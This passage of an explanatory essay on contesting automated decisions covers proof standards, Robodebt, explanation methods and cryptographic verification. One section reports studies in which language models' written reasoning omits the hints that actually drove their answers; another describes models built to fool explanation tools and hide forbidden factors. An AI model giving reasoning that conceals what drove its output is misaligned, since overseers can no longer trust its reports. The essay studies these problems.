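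That meets none of the standards in the table. Suspending on the flag alone would make sense only if missing a cheat were more than five times as bad as suspending an honest courier. The detector wrongly flags only 5% of honest couriers, but that doesn't make this one 95% likely to be guilty. Thinking so is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which confuses the chance that an honest courier is flagged with the chance that a flagged courier is honest.

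The model's score of 0.91 can mislead in the same way. If the developers trained the model on equal numbers of honest and falsified traces and never corrected for this, 0.91 is the probability of fraud when half of all couriers cheat. If only 1% cheat, the probability is about 9%.

Odds make it easier to work out what more the platform would need. The odds of fraud after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that evidence if the courier cheated divided by its probability if she didn't. The odds start at 1 to 99. A flag has a ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so it raises the odds to 19 to 99. A probability of 0.9 is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, so to reach it the platform would need further evidence with a combined ratio of about 47. The table uses invented but plausible figures.

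| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the latest item | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 19 | 16% |
| One flag, then a second, independent one | 19 | 78% |
| One flag, then a fake-GPS app on her phone (present on 40% of cheats' phones and 0.5% of honest couriers') | 80 | 94% |
| One flag, in an underpass where the detector flags half of all honest riders | 1.9 | 2% |

The last row quantifies the courier's undercutting argument, which brings the flag's likelihood ratio close to 1. At exactly 1, the flag would have no bearing on the question.

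A second flag deserves full weight only if it is independent of the first. If the courier rides through the same underpass the next evening, the detector will probably make the same mistake. In the California case *People v. Collins*, an expert multiplied the frequencies of traits such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible to get odds of 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too. The courier and the platform can also dispute the 1% rate. If 20% of the couriers in some district cheat, the probability that a flagged courier there cheated is about 83%.

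### Burdens that move during a dispute

Gordon and colleagues' Carneades model combines burdens and standards of proof with arguments for and against a claim. It divides an argument's premises into three types, according to who has to produce evidence about them.

| Type of premise | Example in the platform's argument | Who has to produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The trace jumped 1.5 km in five seconds | The platform, from the start |
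| Assumption | The trace came from the courier's phone | The platform, but only once she questions it |
| Exception | She was in a tunnel | The courier |

An argument is *defensible* if all its premises hold. An exception counts as a premise that holds unless someone has established the exceptional fact. A claim is acceptable if the arguments for and against it satisfy its assigned proof standard. Gordon and colleagues define three standards. *Scintilla of evidence* requires one defensible argument in favour. *Best argument* requires a defensible argument in favour that has priority over every defensible argument against. *Dialectical validity* requires a defensible argument in favour and none against.

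Suppose the courier sends a map that shows a tunnel, the platform sends one that doesn't, and the reviewer has no reason to prefer either. The outcome then depends only on the standard of proof. Under the scintilla of evidence standard, the tunnel counts as established and the suspension is overturned. Under the best argument standard, the tunnel is not established, because the courier's map has no priority over the platform's, so the suspension stands.

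The model can also change the standard of proof partway through, which is how it represents a shift in the burden of proof. In Gordon and colleagues' murder case, the defendant accepts that he killed with malice but claims self-defence. A witness testifies that the victim attacked him with a knife. This meets his burden of production, which requires only a scintilla of evidence. The standard then changes so that self-defence stands unless the best argument against it outweighs the best argument for it. A second witness testifies that the defendant had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, self-defence succeeds. It would fail in a civil case about the same killing, because there the defendant would also have to persuade the court.

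Gordon and colleagues do not claim that their standards capture legal ones, and they leave "beyond a reasonable doubt" to future research. The priorities among arguments come from outside the model, for example from a jury, so Carneades cannot be used to decide which map to trust. But a designer who uses it must write down who loses if the maps are equally good.

One suggestion is to assign the burden of production to the party with better access to the evidence. The courier knows which way she rode, so it is reasonable to ask her for her route. Only the platform can check whether other couriers' traces jump at the same spot, so she should not have to prove that they do.

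### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The software took the person's income over a longer period from tax office records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student receives benefits from July to December and truthfully reports no income. She graduates, starts work in January and earns A$26,000 by the end of June, when the Australian tax year closes. Averaging spreads this income over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. An Austaxpolicy article about an expert report to the later inquiry identifies students as a group that averaging misjudged, because the tax year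 and the academic year differ.

Such a discrepancy may be a fair reason to ask someone a question, but under Robodebt, a recipient who did not explain it sufficiently owed the debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* calls this a reversal of the onus of proof. People often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand them itself.

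Robodebt also treated silence as evidence. Courts sometimes do this too. Under Dutch civil law, as Gordon and colleagues describe it, a court must accept factual claims that the other side does not question, but a plaintiff who alleges a contract must first support the claim with evidence. Robodebt omitted that step. If people who owe nothing are as likely to ignore a letter as people who owe money, ignoring it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of a debt.

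The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based solely on averaged tax data. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The court declared decisions invalid where the government had relied only on averaged data and had no evidence that the person's income was steady, whether or not that person had in fact been overpaid. Justice Murphy added that the state should have made sure of its legal basis before demanding money, because the recipients had much less information and capacity than it did.

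He approved a settlement of A$112 million but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. More evidence emerged from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that made 57 recommendations. In her preface, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and said there had been little interest in whether the scheme was legal. The inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

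The new evidence reopened the case. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). He noted that the government had kept the scheme going despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Recipients had thus been winning individual challenges while the rule stayed in place for everyone else. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

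### Whether proof is a matter of probability

Many legal theorists and philosophers deny that a high enough probability amounts to proof. Their best-known examples involve *naked statistical evidence*, which concerns a group rather than any individual in it. In one, the organisers of a rodeo know that only 499 of 1,000 spectators paid, but they issued no tickets. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, which exceeds the civil threshold, yet it would be odd if the organisers could sue any of them and win. In a harsher version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part.

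A platform could easily face such a case. Suppose it learns that 95 of the 100 couriers online in a district one night faked their locations, but not which 95. Each courier's probability of having cheated is 0.95, above a threshold of 0.9. Under the formula, the platform should therefore suspend all 100, including the five who are innocent.

Some defenders of the probabilistic view accept this result, noting that eyewitnesses are often unreliable too and that people's preference for them may be unjustified. Others reply that evidence this thin should lower one's estimate, since a party who brings only a statistic has probably failed to look for anything better. That reply works against a platform that could have inspected the phones and didn't, but it doesn't help with the prisoners, where there is nothing more to find. Another proposal replaces the probability of guilt with the likelihood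 ratio. Its supporters argue that the group statistic would count against a person whatever she had done, so the ratio is 1, but philosophers still disagree about whether that is correct.

The most useful argument for someone designing a procedure seems to be one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Christian Dahlman. Verdicts based on naked statistics give nobody an added incentive to obey the rule, because they do not distinguish those who obeyed from those who didn't. If the platform suspends all 100 couriers, the five honest ones gain nothing from their honesty. The designer therefore has a good reason to treat the threshold as necessary but not sufficient, and to also require evidence that would probably have been different if the courier had behaved differently. A flag on her own trace can be such evidence. The fraud rate in her district may affect how much weight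 the flag deserves, but it does not meet this requirement.

The *conjunction problem* arises when a rule has several elements. Suppose a plaintiff must prove two independent elements and establishes each with probability 0.7. Each passes the civil threshold of 0.5, but the probability that both are true is 0.49. The common law arguably treats the whole case as proven once each element is. Edward Cheng replies that one should compare the plaintiff's account with each alternative separately. Here the alternatives have probabilities of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, so the plaintiff wins. Rafal Urbaniak objects that the alternatives add up to 0.51. Another reply is to assess the complete account against all the evidence instead of testing each element separately.

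Whatever the right reading of the common law, the cost formula supports applying the threshold to the probability that every element of a violation holds. If the platform's terms forbid only deliberate falsification, suspending a courier whose phone reported a false position without her knowledge is just as wrongful as suspending one whose phone reported the truth. The joint probability is often higher than the product of the separate probabilities, since people who falsify their location usually mean to. But if a rule has three independent elements and the software tests each at 0.9, it can suspend people at a joint probability of about 0.73. That threshold is right only if a wrongful suspension is about 2.7 times as bad as a missed cheat, whereas a threshold of 0.9 is right if it is nine times as bad.

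## Why an explanation from an interested party is weak evidence

The courier can argue about thresholds and burdens of proof only if she knows the case against her, and usually only the platform can tell her. Suppose it says the main reason for her suspension was the jump in her GPS trace. That explanation may be true and still omit the one fact that would have won her the dispute.

### Four answers to the question "why?"

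An *explanation* describes how a decision came about, and a *justification* gives reasons why the decision is acceptable under the rule that governs it. The researchers Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer drew this distinction for algorithmic decisions. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) report in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that these researchers regard an explanation as a description of the system that informs the person affected. A justification evaluates the outcome, so it has to appeal to something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm.

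Someone who asks why a decision was made may also want *recourse*, meaning advice on what to change to get a better outcome next time, or *contestability*, which requires grounds for revoking the past decision. Huang and Grote point out that recourse presupposes that the decision was correct, whereas a person who contests it suspects that it was wrong.

| What she wants | What the platform might tell the courier |
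|---|---|
| Explanation | The jump in your trace raised your score to 0.91, and we suspend accounts above 0.8 |
| Justification | Our terms forbid falsifying a location, and a jump of 1.5 km in five seconds is good evidence of that |
| Recourse | Turn on high-accuracy positioning before you ride |
| Grounds for a challenge | Our map shows no tunnel on your route, but we last updated it three years ago |

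A reviewer can check the justification against the platform's terms and the trace without trusting the platform, but the explanation is a factual claim about software that only the platform can inspect. This is one reason to agree with Muralidharan and Savulescu that contestability depends less on openness about how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct.

A good justification can still hide the real reason for a decision. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby people to support the local economy, but its real aim is to exclude poorer or ethnically different applicants. Hénin and Le Métayer think a justification needs an external norm, while Tajouri and colleagues think it should seek the recipient's reasoned agreement. For a decision that has to survive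 a challenge, the external norm seems the safer test, because a skilled writer can win agreement with reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. But that test is demanding. Hénin and Le Métayer's tool, Algocate, uses norms to produce evidence for and against a decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues object that it needs a complete logical statement of those norms and a ranking of every argument's strength.

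An accurate explanation can also fail to justify a decision. France's Parcoursup platform assigns school-leavers to university courses with a well-understood matching algorithm, and the state can explain the algorithm and cite the law that authorises it. But Tajouri and colleagues found that rejected applicants mostly did not dispute the algorithm or the law. They believed that good marks should have earned them a place, and the standard replies did not address that.

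### What a counterfactual can reveal

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the decision would have changed if some of the inputs had been different, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Software usually finds one by searching for the smallest change that reverses the outcome. Counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand, and the provider does not have to disclose the model. Huang and Grote find that whether they give people grounds for a challenge depends on what went wrong.

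Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. Kenji, the job applicant mentioned earlier, may be able to demand a review simply because the employer would have hired him had he been white. Other applicants need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. To contest such a rejection, he would need to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness lowered the score and had little bearing on the job.

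The difficulty is finding the right counterfactual. Evidence of discrimination usually concerns things people can't change, such as race or age, so a search for advice on things they can change, such as work experience, will tend to miss it. Checking one forbidden factor at a time can miss it too, since a model might reject a woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Five yes-or-no factors produce 31 combinations to check.

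Counterfactuals are less helpful to the patient in Huang and Grote's example, who doubts a generally accurate health model. The model predicts that the patient, a vegan named Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue and would not have this risk if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why it does not apply to him.

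Counterfactuals are a poor way to reveal errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her if her debt-to-income ratio were below some figure, she can calculate that hers is already lower. But if it tells her instead that it would have approved her with more savings, she learns nothing about the error. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

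Freiesleben and colleagues think surprising explanations prove less. Suppose an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. If she is right to find this absurd, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near her case. But the estimate for her actual application could still be accurate, or its error could be too small to change the bank's decision. Huang and Grote can accept this, because they ask only whether the information is enough to trigger a review. The argument is also weaker against a counterfactual about race, which reveals a forbidden reason even if the model's prediction was accurate.

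### Why the provider gets to choose

Bordt and colleagues argue that *post-hoc* explanations are unsuitable for disputes. An explanation of this kind is produced after the decision, for a model too complex to read directly. They distinguish *cooperative* contexts, in which everyone involved wants the same thing, from *adversarial* ones, in which the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests.

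1. People want explanations so that they can trust a system, contest its decisions or do better next time, and a false explanation is no good for any of these.
2. In a dispute, the provider expects the recipient to use the explanation against her, so she has no incentive to reveal how the system really works. A long relationship might give her a reason to be truthful, but many of these exchanges happen only once.
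3. A complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Many explanations are consistent with the same output.
4. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the data with which the method compares the case. Each choice can be reasonable in itself.
5. She can therefore pick an explanation that suits her, and an outsider has no correct explanation with which to compare it.

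The third step may be the least intuitive, since a computer calculated the decision by a definite procedure. But a person can't use a list of millions of calculations as a reason. Somebody has to summarise them, and there are many ways to do that. SHAP, a popular method, divides a model's score among the inputs by comparing the case with a *reference group*. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a loan applicant has a risk score of 0.8. SHAP splits this into a starting value of 0.4, plus 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, minus 0.1 for a stable job.

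The reference group used in an explanation can determine whether a factor appears to matter at all. Suppose a platform scores couriers with a simple model that starts at 0.1, adds 0.4 if the courier's trace contains a jump, and adds another 0.4 if the courier lives in a district with a lot of fraud. A courier who meets both conditions scores 0.9, so the platform suspends her. Had she lived elsewhere, she would have scored 0.5 and kept her account. Suppose also that 10% of couriers have jumps, both overall and in her district, and that 20% of couriers live in high-fraud districts. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, SHAP takes each input's contribution to her score and subtracts the average contribution in the reference group. The jump is therefore credited with 0.36 in either group, but her district is credited with 0.32 if she is compared with all couriers and zero if she is compared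 only with couriers in her district.

| Reference group | Average score | Due to the jump | Due to her district | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All couriers | 0.22 | +0.36 | +0.32 | 0.90 |
| Couriers in her district | 0.54 | +0.36 | 0 | 0.90 |

Both rows are correct. A platform that did not want to discuss districts could use the second row and report that her district contributed nothing to the score, although the district was decisive. The platform could even defend this comparison as fairer because it is with her neighbours.

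### What Bordt and colleagues found

Bordt and colleagues used standard public datasets to test how much such choices matter. They applied SHAP, LIME and DiCE. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the outputs, while DiCE generates counterfactuals.

| What they varied | What they held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | One person, one model predicting income from 12 features | SHAP gave a large role to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains highest |
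| Choice of counterfactual | One person, one model of credit risk with 20 features | More than 100 different counterfactuals for each person |
| Model, with SHAP | One diabetes patient and the same prediction | Different explanations from two models that agreed on 94% of predictions |
| Model, with counterfactuals | One credit applicant and the same decision | Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for the other |
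| Reference group | One model and one person in an artificial dataset | Almost all the influence moved from one feature to the other |

The paper reports no comparable experiment on settings but cites earlier work on them. LIME's results depend on how many altered copies of a case it makes and how much weight it gives to the copies furthest from the original. Counterfactual explanations depend on how the software measures the size of a change. Researchers have found sensible defaults for some settings, which reduces the provider's freedom to choose but does not remove it.

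The most worrying result comes from two models that Bordt and colleagues trained on a breast cancer dataset. One was trained properly and was 96% accurate, while the other was trained on random labels and was 36% accurate. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so a recipient who found the second model's explanation plausible would have had no hint that the model had learned nothing.

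These experiments show that a provider often has a choice of explanations, but they don't measure how often providers abuse it. The datasets are small, and several results only illustrate individual cases, though the supplement also gives the first few cases from each test set. The methods sometimes agree closely. SHAP and DiCE also arguably answer different questions, in which case their disagreement is no contradiction. Bordt and colleagues say this supports their argument, because nobody has settled which question the provider must answer.

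The argument applies somewhat differently to counterfactuals. One query to the model would settle whether the courier would have kept her account if she lived elsewhere, but the provider can choose which true counterfactual to report. The claim that her district "contributed nothing" is harder to refute, because its meaning depends on a reference group that the courier may never hear about.

### Hiding a forbidden factor

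A provider can even design a model to mislead the explanation method, as Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated for LIME and SHAP in 2020. Both methods query the model about artificial cases, made by altering real ones, and many of these look unlike any real person. The provider can therefore train a detector to tell artificial cases from real ones. The model then uses the forbidden factor, such as race, when a case looks real and something harmless when it looks artificial. The explanation method works as intended, but it mostly describes how the model treats artificial cases.

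*Fairwashing* is the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. In 2020, Christopher Anders and colleagues showed that a provider could also manipulate explanations based on gradients, which measure how quickly a model's output changes with each input. Slack and colleagues extended their own earlier work to counterfactual explanations in 2021.

Bordt and colleagues later showed that a provider does not need such tricks. An examiner who reads the code might find a detector for artificial cases, but she would find it much harder to argue that the provider should have chosen a different but equally accurate type of model. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that a decision-maker could in theory also adjust the content and delivery of an explanation to make a challenge less likely.

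As a defence, the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh propose requiring the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this is too limited, because an applicant should be able to contest a rejection if he would have succeeded as a member of another race, even if race was not the primary reason for the rejection.

### Reasons written by a language model

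A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but this may not be an accurate record of how it reached the answer. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they concluded that it had influenced the model and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

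A likelihood ratio roughly measures how much a model's silence about a forbidden factor should change a reviewer's belief that the model used it. Suppose a model that uses the factor mentions it 25% of the time, and a model that does not use it never mentions it. The ratio for silence is then 0.75, so a reviewer who starts out 50% sure that the factor played a part should still be about 43% sure after reading reasoning that omits it. A mention would settle the question under these assumptions. Written reasons can therefore be good evidence against the party that supplies them even when they are poor evidence in its favour.

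In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model did very well on this test but badly on Chen and colleagues' test, which suggests that how faithful a model appears depends heavily on what the test is designed to detect. Reversing a question exposes contradictions, but it would not expose a model that consistently relied on a hint. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and their rates may differ.

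If a language model wrote the reasons for the courier's suspension, a reviewer could still assess them as a justification by checking whether the trace and the terms support the conclusion. She should not treat them as proof that nothing else influenced the decision. The platform can also still select which reasons to give, by generating several sets and sending the courier the one that is hardest to contest.

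### Ways to reduce the dependence on the provider

An *inherently interpretable* model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, needs no separate explanation. If the courier could read the three-part formula above, she would see the 0.4 for her district, and no choice of reference group could hide it. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting. The provider still chooses the inputs, and one of them could be a proxy for a forbidden factor. A simple model may also make more mistakes, which would hurt honest couriers.

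If the platform keeps a complex model, Bordt and colleagues recommend testing its decisions directly. An examiner needs to query the model even to check whether the provider's explanations relate to it at all. With that access, she can ignore the explanations and test for discrimination herself, on cases she chooses. In the courier's dispute, she could submit the same trace with a different home district and see the score fall from 0.9 to 0.5. This works only if she queries the same model the platform used, which requires separate proof. Access to the source code and training data would allow more powerful tests, but would also require staff and money that many examiners lack. Bordt and colleagues do not say which legal requirements an examiner can check with query access alone.

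Huang and Grote propose giving some of this access to the person affected. She would submit her own what-if questions, up to a limit, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. The provider would no longer choose the counterfactuals, and her questions could draw on facts about her life that only she knows. The limit is needed because people could use unlimited queries to reconstruct the model or extract private information. The platform also risks a cheat using his questions to find out which traces escape suspension. A case worker could reduce that risk by asking only about factors relevant to the complaint, though this would cost more than an automatic message.

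Another remedy is to fix the explanation method, its settings and the reference group before any dispute begins. The platform could not then change the reference group from all couriers to her neighbours once it knew what she was complaining about. But it would still choose the model, and knowing the method in advance would make it easier to design a model that makes the method give misleading explanations, as Slack and colleagues did. A fixed method would therefore work better if an examiner also tested the model on cases that the platform could not predict.

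The courier could instead bring her own expert, whose incentives would be opposed to the platform's. That expert would be just as free to pick a method that suits the courier's case, so the reviewer might get two incompatible SHAP charts and have no principled way to choose between them. The expert is more useful for finding counterfactuals that the platform left out, because each side can check these by running the model. A reviewer could reasonably give such results more weight than either side's account of which factor mattered most.

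### When interests are aligned

Post-hoc explanations can still be useful when the people producing them have no reason to deceive. If the platform's engineers want to know why their model flags so many honest riders, they have no reason to deceive themselves, and conflicting explanations may even help. SHAP might point them to the jumps, while counterfactuals might show that most of these riders would have been cleared on a different route. The engineers can then correct the model for underpasses and see whether the false flags disappear. Bordt and colleagues give similar examples from scientific research and from medicine, where a developer of skin cancer diagnosis software wants to give doctors the most helpful explanations it can.

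Aligned interests do not guarantee a correct explanation. If a medical dataset contains patients' ages but not whether they smoke, an explanation may attribute a disease to age when smoking caused it. Interests can also diverge later. A hospital and a software company may cooperate while they develop an AI system, but if a patient sues over a missed cancer, each may want an explanation that clears it of blame.

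## Showing that the announced procedure was followed

An examiner's tests are relevant to the courier's case only if the platform used the model the examiner tested on the evening of the suspension. So the courier also needs evidence that the platform followed its announced procedure.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) showed how cryptography can supply such evidence. Kroll and colleagues call the property to be proved *procedural regularity*, which a 2016 post on *Accountable Algorithms* defines as making decisions under a rule announced in advance and applied consistently in all cases. For the courier, this means that the platform fixed its fraud rule before her trace arrived, applied that rule to her actual inputs, and applied the same rule to everyone else. Proof of this addresses a suspicion that the platform changed the rule afterwards or made an exception of her, but not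 an objection that the rule itself is bad.

### What the record has to contain

Brandes calls a decision record *sufficient* if it is true and a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, re-derive it and challenge it. These uses lead to ten questions that a record should answer. The table applies the five most relevant to the courier, with invented details.

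| Item | Entry in the courier's record | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | Fraud rule 4.2, with its model file and its threshold of 0.8 | Apply the same rule again |
| Inputs | The stored trace, with the account and phone that sent it | Check that the trace is hers |
| Authority | The software, under a named manager's standing approval | Ask whether that manager could give such an approval |
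| Period of validity | Suspended for 14 days from 19 March, under a rule in force since 1 March | Check that the rule applied that evening, and see when the suspension ends |
| Route of challenge | The appeals team, within 30 days; maps and photographs count as evidence | Tell her where to complain and what to send |

The other questions are what someone asserted, why a decision was needed, what the decision does not establish, what must remain true for it to stand, and whether anyone can repeat it. For example, a record might state that the suspension does not establish deliberate fraud. Another delivery company that saw the suspension would then have less excuse for treating the courier as a proven cheat.

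Software can check that a record has the right fields, but this is a weak test. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three invented records, each with a single defect. Checking them against a standard template caught all 51 variants that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had blank or missing details or fields that contradicted each other. Three further checks caught the rest, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects, so the results are weak evidence about mistakes in real records.

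One of the invented records passed every check although its decision was wrong. Its rule classed a change to a clinical trial's main outcome as material if the change came after enrolment began. The record listed an expected start date later than the change, yet concluded that the change was material. The general checks missed the error because catching it requires applying the rule. A reader who applies the rule finds the error immediately and can see from the record where to object, so a good record can make a wrong decision easier to overturn.

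Real records are often much less helpful. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and they send a version to a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, and one platform had filled the required facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty". None listed a way to challenge the decision, but the database has no field for this, and the law requires platforms to give that information directly to the affected person. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

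A record also needs to show when it was written. American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, because later reasons may be rationalisations. One of Brandes's checks therefore flags any record made more than 24 hours after its decision. But the platform also writes the timestamp, so it can pass off a new rule as an old one by entering an earlier date. A reviewer needs evidence of the date that the platform could not have altered afterwards.

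### Committing to the rule in advance

A *cryptographic commitment* meets this need by fixing the content of a file without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. If the platform publishes the fingerprint of its rule on 1 March, any rule it substitutes later will not match.

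The platform should add a long random number to the file before it computes the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone who guessed the rest of the rule could compute the fingerprint for every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and see which one matched. With the random number, the commitment is *hiding* (the fingerprint does not reveal the content) as well as *binding* (the platform cannot change the content).

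Kroll and colleagues combine commitments with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the courier's case, their method would work as follows.

1. Before the rule takes effect, the platform publishes a commitment to it, including the model and the threshold.
2. When the courier's case arises, the platform commits to the inputs. It can give her the trace and the random number, so that she can check that this commitment really contains her trace.
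3. The platform announces the suspension and publishes a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives that outcome.
4. The courier, or anyone else, runs a short program that checks the proof against both commitments.

Fraudsters don't learn the model or the threshold, so the platform has one less excuse for telling couriers nothing. But the courier doesn't learn them either, so she still needs another way to find out why she was suspended.

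*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a protocol that lets a verifier check a long calculation without repeating it. Most provers for large models rely on sumcheck, which suits neural networks because they consist mostly of sums of products. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, in each of which the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a simple polynomial. A false claim passes a round only if the prover's polynomial differs from the correct one but happens to agree with it at that random number. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. If the verifier chooses among 10¹⁸ numbers, a false claim about a sum of a million terms, which takes 20 rounds, passes with a probability of at most 40 in 10¹⁸.

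The verifier also has to check that the proof refers to the right commitment. In *NanoZK* (2026), a protocol for language models, she first checks that the commitment to the model's weights matches the identity of the announced model. Without this check, a platform could get by with proving that *some* model suspends the courier, and such a model exists for almost any trace. She also has to know that only one fraud rule was in force, because a platform that published ten commitments on the same day could pick whichever suited each case.

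Someone other than the platform should hold a dated copy of the commitment. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes using a blockchain for this, a shared public ledger on which nobody can back-date an entry. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a similar design for court-ordered surveillance. In that design, judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done and prove that their actions were consistent, without alerting the people under investigation.

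### What a proof costs

Checking a proof usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, but producing one for a large model is still slow. Proving time does not rise in proportion to the model's size, though. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covered took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, about 104 times as many. The table gives other results that Xia and colleagues collected. The developers used different hardware and settings, so the figures do not rank the systems. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of one.

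| System | What it proves | Parameters | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 270 million | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds per token |
| VeriLoRA | One step of further training | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

The company Attestable reports far better performance, with proofs for 53 tokens a second from a model with 31 billion parameters. That figure comes from its own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

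Some published estimates of the time needed are too high. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 23 days of work on commitments and 18 days of proving. That calculation multiplies the time for a single pass by 2,000. But a provider can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment, as Xia and colleagues point out, and newer systems prove a whole generated text together.

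Faster methods tend to give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method committed to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then revealed only those along a path through the network. A single check could therefore miss an error elsewhere. A provider can also run the model in a sealed part of a processor that produces evidence of what it ran. This is fast, but the courier has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

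Proving time may be less of a problem in the courier's case, since a model that scores GPS traces is normally much smaller than a language model. Xia and colleagues cite slowdowns of between about ten and a thousand times. If the platform needs a millisecond to score a trace, a proof might take up to a second, plus some fixed overhead. The platform could also commit to every decision but produce proofs only for those that somebody disputes or an auditor selects at random. If it broke its own rule in 1% of decisions, an auditor who checked 300 decisions at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

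Provers work with whole numbers, so engineers have to convert a model before they can prove its results, and the conversion can slightly change its scores. A courier who scores 0.801 on the original might score 0.799 on the converted version and keep her account. The platform therefore has to make its decisions with the converted version. A proof may also cover less than people assume. In a modified version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, nothing tied the proof to the values of the model's weights, and the proof still passed when they changed the weights alone.

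### Narrowing a dispute to a single step

*Refereed computation* avoids most of this overhead if two parties have each run the same computation. Suppose the courier's score takes a million steps to compute. The platform gets 0.91, while an auditor with a copy of the committed model and trace gets 0.62. Each has kept a fingerprint of the computer's memory after every step. They agree on the starting state but not the final one, and a referee must find out who is wrong without running the whole computation.

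1. The referee asks both for their fingerprints after step 500,000.
2. If the fingerprints match, she looks for the error in the second half. If they differ, she looks in the first half.
3. She asks for the fingerprints at the midpoint of the remaining stretch, and continues in this way until one step is left.

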